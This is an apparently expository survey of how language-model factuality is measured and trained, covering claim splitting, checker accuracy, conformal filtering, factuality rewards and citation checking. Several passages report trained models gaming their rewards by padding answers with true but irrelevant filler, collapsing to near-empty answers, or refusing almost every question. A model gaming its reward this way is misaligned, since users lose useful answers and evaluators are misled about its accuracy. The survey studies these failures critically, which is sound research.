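*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training models on forecasting questions also improved their calibration on other tasks. The models were better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning in many subjects. They could not search during these tests, so better research can't explain the result. This improvement would be expected if forecasting practice taught the models to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

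This is encouraging, because the models had not trained on such questions. But a model that was overconfident everywhere could get the same result by lowering its confidence equally on every answer. A rise in AUC on the same tests would be stronger evidence.

A model can also become better calibrated without making fewer false statements, by giving the same wrong answers with lower confidence. Turtel, Ye, Afifi and their colleagues evaluated their trained models only on forecasts. It is not yet known whether this training makes a model's other statements more truthful, and finding out would require checking the claims in its ordinary prose.

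## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

Evaluators usually score a model's ordinary prose by splitting it into atomic claims, looking for evidence on each one and counting how many the evidence supports. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this method, and most later checkers follow the same steps.

### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this about Lena Hartvig, an invented engineer:

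> Lena Hartvig was a Danish engineer born in 1921. She designed the Norholm Bridge, which opened in 1958. Her bridges are poems in steel. The following year she won the city's engineering prize.

The evaluator first selects the sentences that evidence could confirm or refute, and drops the third because it is praise. The other three contain six claims, but the last claim makes no sense alone because "the following year" and "the city" refer to earlier sentences. The evaluator rewrites it with the missing context as "Lena Hartvig won Norholm's engineering prize in 1959".

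A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a second language model compares the claim with the search results. Because the program runs its own search, the check doesn't depend on any pages cited by the model being evaluated.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hartvig was Danish | Encyclopaedia entry agrees | Supported |
| Hartvig was an engineer | Encyclopaedia entry agrees | Supported |
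| Hartvig was born in 1921 | Encyclopaedia entry gives 1912 | Not supported |
| Hartvig designed the Norholm Bridge | Encyclopaedia entry agrees | Supported |
| The Norholm Bridge opened in 1958 | Newspaper report agrees | Supported |
| Hartvig won Norholm's engineering prize in 1959 | Nothing found | Not supported |

Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 4/6 or 67%. The detail level is the number of supported claims, here 4.

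Precision alone rewards hedging. If the model had written only "Lena Hartvig was a Danish engineer", its precision would have been 100%. Evaluators therefore often add a measure of recall, based on a fixed number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain. For a text with *N* claims, of which *S* are supported,

precision = *S*/*N*, recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

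F1@K is zero if no claim is supported. With *K* set to 8, the biography has a recall of 50% and an F1@8 of 0.57. The table compares it with the one-sentence version and with a longer text of the same precision.

| Text | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@2 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The biography | 6 | 4 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| A longer biography | 12 | 8 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

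The one-sentence text ranks first when *K* is 2 and last when *K* is 8, so *K* sets how much detail counts as enough. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on one benchmark with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. This recall measures only quantity. When *K* is 8, any eight supported claims earn full recall, even if they leave out what the reader most needed to know.

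F1@K can also encourage guessing. Until a text has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the biography, that threshold is 29%, whereas an extra claim raises expected precision only if its chance is above 67%. Training a model on precision therefore discourages doubtful claims that training on F1@K would reward.

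### What each method changed

Min and colleagues checked claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They measured whether a chosen source, Wikipedia, supported each claim, rather than whether the claim was true. In a training experiment from October 2026, changing the evidence source moved scores more than changing the training method did.

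FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly fit these assumptions, but an essay on a disputed policy would not. The score also leaves out prompts the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the score with the share of prompts declined and the average number of claims per response. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, for example, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37.

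SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), extended the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia and scores responses with F1@K. According to Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VERISCORE* (2024), SAFE kept FActScore's instructions for extracting claims and added two steps, rewriting vague references and removing irrelevant claims. They found that the second step also removed claims worth checking. SAFE still extracted statements that no search could settle, such as "I am 1000% better".

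VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe one event or state, with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it, so it can replace words like "she" with a name while extracting the claim. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those from another method and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, they were told to pick the list with the most verifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

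*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which adds a check for ambiguity. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies without making clear whether both companies made both advances. Claimify tries to resolve the ambiguity using the surrounding text. If it can't, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids scoring a model on a misreading of its output, but a model that writes ambiguously would also go unchecked.

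| Method | Claims extracted | Missing context | Evidence and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Everything | Not restored | Wikipedia; precision |
| SAFE | Everything, then removes irrelevant claims | Restored in a separate step | Google; F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Restored during extraction | Google; F1@K, with *K* set to the median number of claims |
| Claimify | Verifiable claims from unambiguous sentences | Restored first, with inferred words in brackets | Extraction only |

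VeriScore's *K* depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a long-winded model can lower the others' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which has the same drawback.

Metropolitansky and Larson found that Claimify did better than the other extractors they tested. But they used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to grade them, and they used their own grading criteria.

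### How checkers compare with people

When the evaluator picked the best version for each model, Min and colleagues' automatic checker came within two percentage points of the FActScore that people assigned. Wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out in this score, so a checker can match the human score closely and rank models well but still be unreliable about any particular claim. A program that labelled claims at random would give every model about 50%, only eight points from ChatGPT's human-assigned score of 58%.

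"Not supported" also rarely means "false". In Song and colleagues' study, people read search results for 320 claims and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. About 94% of the claims that VeriScore would count against a model were therefore inconclusive rather than contradicted. Three people each labelled a set of 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them.

More recent tests show that checking is still hard. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of splitting on six sets of labelled texts, using the same small checker, MiniCheck, with most of them. Their best system had an average F1 of 71.75%, a score that combines precision and recall in assigning the labels. With VeriScore's instructions, the checker's balanced accuracy was 82% on single sentences from ChatGPT but only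 52% on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

Long answers are hard to check partly because a single error can change the label of the whole text. VeriScore's instructions produced 28 claims per Copilot answer. If all 28 are true and the checker has an independent 95% chance of accepting each one, it will reject at least one in 76% of such answers.

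A checker can also reach the right label for a bad reason. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that small open models checked atomic claims with 57% to 87% accuracy on four benchmarks, but that the evidence behind a correct verdict often does not support the full claim. Stronger models may do better than the small ones in these two papers.

### How splitting fails

Most splitting errors are small, but some can reverse a verdict. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found splitting errors in 11 of 120 passages, and in five of them the errors slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the bad splits changed the average score by only 0.006.

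The most common worry is that a claim loses needed context when it is separated from its text. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that he opposes regulation of AI and reject an accurate sentence. Because some omissions are harmless, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest testing whether adding the context would change the verdict. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the 2000 Florida recount doesn't need to name the court, because only one fits the description.

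A splitter can also change what the text claims. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text that gives a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces it with the correct date, the checker will count a false statement as supported. Strong splitters may make this error more often, because they are more likely to have learned the correct date.

Trivial claims inflate precision. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California also implies that California exists. Suppose a splitter adds three trivial claims to the Hartvig biography, including "Lena Hartvig was born" and "The Norholm Bridge is a bridge". Precision rises from 67% to 78%, although the text hasn't changed. Repeated claims can also push the score too high or too low. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping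 claims, so a single mistake in that statement could count several times.

Some texts mislead even though every claim in them is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that calls her queen, then says that her father excluded her from the succession and that her half-brother took the throne. Wikipedia supports each claim, but the text leaves out how she became queen. FActScore gives it high precision, and F1@K would penalise it only for being short.

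The connection between two claims can be false even when both claims are true. If Hartvig inspected a bridge and it collapsed the next day, "the bridge collapsed because of Hartvig's inspection" reports two real events but asserts an unproven causal link. If a splitter keeps only the events, the sentence will pass because the link is never checked. Song and colleagues give a real example. The claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct is hard to split because its meaning lies in the link between the event and its consequences.

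### When splitting makes checking worse

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting a text into claims helps a checker judge the whole text. The table shows some of their results as balanced accuracy.

| Texts | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore's splits | FActScore's splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
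| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The last row fits this only partly, because VeriScore's splits improved balanced accuracy even for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest checker.

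They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Short claims are easier to judge, but each one needs its own search, and each search or split can introduce an error. Suppose these errors spoil 5% of verdicts without splitting and 15% with it. If a weak checker would otherwise judge 60% of whole texts and 80% of split ones correctly, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker would otherwise judge 85% and 90% correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from 81% to 77%.

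The effect of splitting also depends on the length of the text, which Hu and colleagues varied by combining sentences. Splitting a single sentence into nine claims lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence texts, the score rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Better splits and better evidence both reduce the damage. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for and correct errors in FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results only when each small claim came with evidence chosen for it. Reusing the evidence for the original claim could make results worse.

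*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the checker, found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. An evaluator who only needs a verdict on a short text can often skip splitting. For a long text, claim-by-claim labels still show a reader where the errors are.

### Training the splitter

Some researchers have responded by training splitters. The method in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) learns how finely to split a text for a particular checker. Huang rewards a splitter for covering the whole text, adding nothing to it and avoiding overlap. Each reward is meant to stop the splitter from exploiting weaknesses in the others. For example, a splitter that returned the text unchanged would do well on the first two but score zero on the third.

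Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter with GRPO, the method described earlier for forecasting models. The reward combined correct formatting, a checklist for good splitting, and whether the checker assigned the right label. The trained splitter produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's instructions and fewer than 2 for the method from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. Average F1 was two points higher with the trained splitter than with VeriScore's instructions, a modest gain for the extra training. They used MiniCheck in both training and testing, so the splitter may be partly tuned to that checker.

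Tran, Mai and Le (2026) repair bad splits with rules rather than asking the language model to repair its own splits, which they show can introduce new errors while fixing old ones. In an example from *CREDENCE*, a rule changes "He received the Nobel Prize" to "Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize".

### Confidence in single claims

All these methods need outside evidence. Repeated sampling, described earlier for short answers, can find doubtful claims in whole texts without it and with less effort. If only three of ten new biographies give 1921 as Hartvig's birth year, the date is probably a guess.

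Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared versions of this idea in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The simplest version worked about as well as any. It uses a small model to estimate how likely it is that each new text implies the claim, then averages those estimates to get the claim's confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence worked less well. Turning each claim into a question did worst, because many questions have several right answers. A model asked for Katherine Ryan's profession could correctly answer "comedian" once and "actor" the next time.

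The best method for each model and set of topics had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80, so it ranked claims much better than chance but made many mistakes. The scores can help an evaluator decide which claims to check first, but they were poorly calibrated and can't be used as probabilities without correction.

Deleting the least confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, the filter deleted about 27 right ones and 23 wrong ones, leaving about 45 right and 5 wrong. Another language model labeled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, so these figures include that model's errors.

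### Deleting claims to meet an error rate

Conformal filtering chooses the cut-off for deleting claims based on a target, such as no unsupported claims in 95% of answers, rather than deleting an arbitrary share such as half. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested it in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* on answers that a model wrote after up to three rounds of searching.

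The evaluator starts with a set of calibration answers whose claims already have labels. Every claim gets a score, which in this test was higher if a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim. For each calibration answer, the evaluator finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every unsupported claim. With *n* calibration answers and a permitted error rate *α*, the evaluator usually sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The evaluator then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

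Rehman and Yeh used 30 calibration answers. For a 95% target, the position in the ranking is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the filter uses the highest cut-off that any calibration answer needs. A new answer is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the chance that it needs an even higher cut-off is 1/31, and the filter succeeds about 97% of the time.

The guarantee is that a new answer, once filtered, has a probability of at least 1 − *α* of containing no unsupported claims. It assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions and that the calibration labels are correct. It holds only on average over that mix, so the filter may fail much more often on one topic than on another. The labels are a weak point in this test, because the same model wrote the answers, split them and labelled the claims.

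Across six combinations of model and question set, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported before filtering. Filtering with the 95% target raised this to 96% to 97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. The table shows how much this affects the results for GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions and on questions people typed into a search engine.

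| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Share of those fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 80% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Trivia | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |
| Search engine | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Search engine | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |

On the trivia questions, the stricter target left fewer answers but made them more reliable. On the search-engine questions, it removed all the text from 90% of the answers and hardly improved the rest. Of the answers that still had text, 28% contained an unsupported claim, even though the filter met its 95% target. The 28% figure is rough because each test had only 30 answers, of which about three still had text.

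The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the quality of the score affects how much text the filter keeps. A filter that ranked claims at random could still meet the target by deleting nearly everything. Resemblance to a document is a crude measure of truth. "Lena Hartvig was born in 1921" closely resembles an encyclopaedia entry that gives 1912, so the false claim could score higher than a true one about her less well-documented work.

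## Training models on claim-checking scores

Developers can also use a claim checker's score as a training reward, to teach the model to make fewer false claims. Factual precision is the obvious score, but it favours saying less. One true claim scores 100%, while 45 true claims out of 50 score 90%. If the model can't tell which five claims are false, its expected score is highest when it states only the claim it is surest of.

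### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared in August 2025, tried to fix this with a reward that has three terms. For an answer with *T* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*,

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *S*) + μ*R*.

The first term is close to precision, and the added 1 avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, though each extra true claim adds less than the one before. The third term rewards relevance. The original model writes its own answer and then judges which of the two is better, and *R* is 1 if it picks the new one and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table leaves out relevance.

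| Answer | Precision | First term | With detail, λ = 0.01 | With detail, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim out of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 true claims out of 10 | 100% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 45 true claims out of 50 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

The added 1 halves the score of the one-claim answer, so extreme brevity is no longer an advantage. An answer with ten safe claims still scores higher than the long answer unless detail has a large weight.

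Relevance matters because a model can raise the other two terms by writing true things that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which had to answer from memory. They first trained it to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. The checker, VeriScore, originally took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

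The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
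| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline gains of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in detail come from the version that rewards precision and relevance and gives the detail term no weight. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers either, perhaps because of the added 1, but it made them less useful. Rewarding precision and detail without relevance made them even less useful. That version had the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements.

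Hedging alone can't explain these results, because a model that only deleted claims could not have gained supported ones. But the imitation stage by itself raised precision to 55.9% while cutting supported claims to 17.5. Nearly half of the gain in precision therefore came with a loss of detail. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of supported claims above its original level.

Some of the new answers are also vaguer. The original model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York included an invented figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year, while the trained model's answer described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city. The vaguer answer is better if the model can't produce the correct number reliably.

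The researchers did not have people check the claims, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer. They used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, but ran it with different models for each.

### Five methods rebuilt

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports rebuilding this method and four others. FLAME trains a model on pairs of its own answers to prefer the one with higher precision. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions with known answers. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and also checks facts in the model's reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model knows each answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and uses it to adjust the reward.

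None of the five methods reproduced in full. The table compares some of the published results with what Amatya and colleagues measured in each method's original set-up.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, gain over its baseline | +24.8 | −2.6 |
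| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, refusals excluded | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Biography precision, gain over original model | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH | Precision on questions it should know, gain | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these comparisons are unfair to the methods. The FactAlign run left out part of the training data, and the model that FactAlign's developers released scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from. Chen and colleagues' method was run for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and the run adjusted only a small add-on to the model. The average reward barely moved, but Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that such a short run doesn't show what the full method can do.

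FLAME is the only method that was rebuilt at a much larger size, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its precision on biographies was 54.2%, compared with 53.9% for a model trained only to imitate examples and 51.6% after standard preference training. Most of FLAME's advantage over standard preference training therefore came from avoiding the loss of precision that standard training caused.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between the groups' papers and released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. They supplied missing data for the method's final stage and confirmed that they had lost its settings for this model.

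Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave every version the same tests. The table shows results on 490 biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The relevance filter is a language model that stops off-topic claims from earning credit.

| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered | TruthfulQA accuracy |
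|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH improved filtered precision, but with an average of less than half a supported claim per biography. Chen and colleagues' method raised filtered F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain is no longer significant if a full answer needs 23 supported claims instead of 20.

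The comparison is limited to one 8-billion-parameter model, trained once per method with smaller budgets than the original papers used. The final reinforcement learning stage, where the methods differ most, changed long-answer precision by less than three points, so the table mostly reflects the earlier imitation stage. For example, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy with Chen and colleagues' method appeared before reinforcement learning began.

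### One-word answers, refusals and filler

FAITH shows how short answers can make a model look accurate. Its average biography fell from 274 words to 3 because the model imitated the short reference answers in the training data, and the reward did not reverse this. On a second set of long-answer questions, FAITH's precision was 10% because answers without any claims counted as zero. Excluding those answers raises it to 78%, which would be the highest of any method.

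KnowRL's published gain depends on leaving refusals out of the metric. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 SimpleQA questions to the released KnowRL model and the model it was trained from. The starting model refused 10% of them and answered 9 of the other 449 correctly (2.0%). The KnowRL model refused 93% and answered 2 of the other 35 correctly (5.7%).

The reward explains the refusals, because an attempt earns more on average than a refusal only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Under this rule, a model that is right 2% of the time should refuse nearly everything, and users may well prefer that to hundreds of wrong answers. Refusing more often doesn't mean that the model knows more. Amatya and colleagues' own runs were unstable. Four ended with the model refusing at least 97% of training questions, while in the run that followed the paper's full recipe, the model refused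 almost none.

Chen and colleagues' reward can favor filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant. In a run without the relevance term, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez admitted ignorance, then gave general facts about garden designers. Its answer scored 0.93 on the reward's first term. The relevance term could not have corrected this, because it adds at most 0.1, so an irrelevant answer with a first-term score of 0.93 still beats a relevant one with 0.80.

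This proves that the loophole exists, but not that the rebuilt model learned to use it. Filler appeared in 36% of its biographies, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The low win rates in Chen and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence that models learn to pad their answers.

### What the checker gets wrong

Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Its verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

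VeriScore therefore makes models look less accurate than they are. If those rates held for all of the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of its claims would have support, rather than 35%. The 57% estimate is rough because the sample was not random and leaves out claims on which the two people disagreed. A model trained on VeriScore loses reward for true claims that a search fails to confirm, so it may learn to stick to well-documented facts.

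The relevance filter makes a similar mistake. It lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the second set of questions. But people agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim, so the true drop is probably smaller.

Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. The switch also changed the ranking of the methods, moving Chen and colleagues' method from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The finding that no method clearly helps therefore depends partly on which source is used for checking.

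### Fewer claims, or fewer false ones?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. An answer earns 1 point only if the evidence supports every claim in it, and it loses up to 0.2 points for giving little information. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 77% of the time and one with 50 claims earns it 8% of the time, so the penalty is too small to offset the advantage of making fewer claims.

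Consistent with this arithmetic, their models learned to give short, evasive answers. The table shows the average number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were correct, before and after training. The FActScore questions here are about biographies, the LongFact questions cover many topics, and the FACTS Grounding questions are about a document given to the model.

| Model and test | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
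|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8, then 6.1 | 11.8, then 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3, then 14.3 | 2.3, then 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1, then 3.9 | 1.4, then 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8, then 3.1 | 15.9, then 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7, then 14.5 | 3.6, then 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1, then 5.1 | 2.1, then 0.3 |

On biographies, where most claims were false, training removed many false claims and few or no true ones. On LongFact, where Qwen3-4B was already about 90% accurate, training removed six true claims along with two false ones. On FACTS Grounding, the models left out facts that were available in the document, though the shorter answers may still have given readers enough information.

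Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the old model's, but this had little effect. The old answers were full of errors, which may be why the judge kept preferring the new model's short ones. The second rewarded the model for making more claims, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the options tested.

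*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, reports better results with a similar reward. The reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the documents that a search retrieves, and 0 otherwise. Training reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

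The model was similarly selective on short questions. On PopQA, a trivia test, its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and its right answers only from about 20% to 18%, because it now declined 55% of the questions. When told to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. It had learned no new facts but had become much better at declining the questions it would get wrong.

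An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly than a precision reward does, so something else must have kept the answers informative. It was probably the penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, because the model began to give short, uninformative answers when the researchers made this penalty too weak. Wang and colleagues had removed the penalty, which may explain why their models' answers lost more true claims. The all-or-nothing reward also doesn't penalise invented details that no retrieved document mentions.

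The same paper also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 62% to 41%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare the quality of answers, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9. The drop with VeriScore fits Chen and colleagues' finding that answers get worse when relevance isn't rewarded.

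*Only Say What You Know* tested the three-term reward on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The F1@K score fell by 0.7 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.5 on Qwen3-8B, but rose by 1.7 on Qwen3-14B. It rose by 6.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Amatya and colleagues used, so their short training run may explain part of their poor result. These models are small by current standards, and the effect on the largest models is unknown.

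The paper's own method did better, gaining about 5 to 10 points. It teaches the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps. The Qwen3 models' F1 scores rose while their answers became 56% to 63% shorter. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B simply to decline when unsure cut its F1 score from 65.6 to 30.2.

Another option is to reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, so an answer can lose points for what it omits. This method needs no web searches during training, whereas computing a VeriScore reward took about 33 searches. With any such checklist, however, a true and useful fact that isn't on the list adds nothing to the coverage score.

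### Letting the user choose

Readers differ in how many errors they will accept in exchange for more detail. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take the required accuracy as part of the request.

The training data came from biographies written by Mistral-7B. Each biography was split into claims, and the model estimated how likely each claim was to be true. The least likely claims were then deleted until Wikipedia supported a target share of those left. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples, each pairing a target with a biography that met it. Unlike the conformal filter, the trained model doesn't need claims deleted after it writes. The table shows how often its new biographies met the target.

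| Required precision | Original model, no instruction | Original model, told the target | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Instructions alone didn't work, and training helped most at the strictest setting. But at every setting, more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed the target, so a user could not rely on it. Surprisingly, a user who needs 80% accuracy would succeed more often by asking for 100%, since a fully correct biography also meets the 80% target, though it would probably include less detail.

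## Citations that a reader can check

Readers who can't rely on a model's accuracy can check its claims themselves, and a citation saves them from having to search for evidence. Citing a source also commits the model to the claims that the source exists, supports the sentence and deserves trust.

Take the invented engineer Lena Hartvig again, and suppose a model correctly writes that her Norholm Bridge opened in 1958. The model could cite a history of Danish bridges that doesn't exist. It could cite Hartvig's encyclopaedia entry, which is reliable but doesn't support the sentence because it gives no opening date. Or it could cite a souvenir shop's web page that supports the sentence but doesn't deserve trust because it gets most other dates wrong. The sentence is true in all three cases, so a claim checker that runs its own search wouldn't catch the bad citations.

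Different citation failures need different checks, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes them for court cases. A database lookup catches a case that doesn't exist, but only careful reading shows that a real case doesn't support the point. To find out whether a later court has overturned the case, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks what happened to each ruling. Most other fields have no citator. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The first two checks can miss this problem, because the link can work and the page can match the answer word for word.

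### How models produce citations

A model without a search tool writes references from memory. Its typical failure is a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist, like the invented birthdays described earlier.

A model with a search tool usually receives numbered passages and marks each sentence with a passage number as it writes. The cited sources nearly always exist, but a passage may not support the sentence that cites it.

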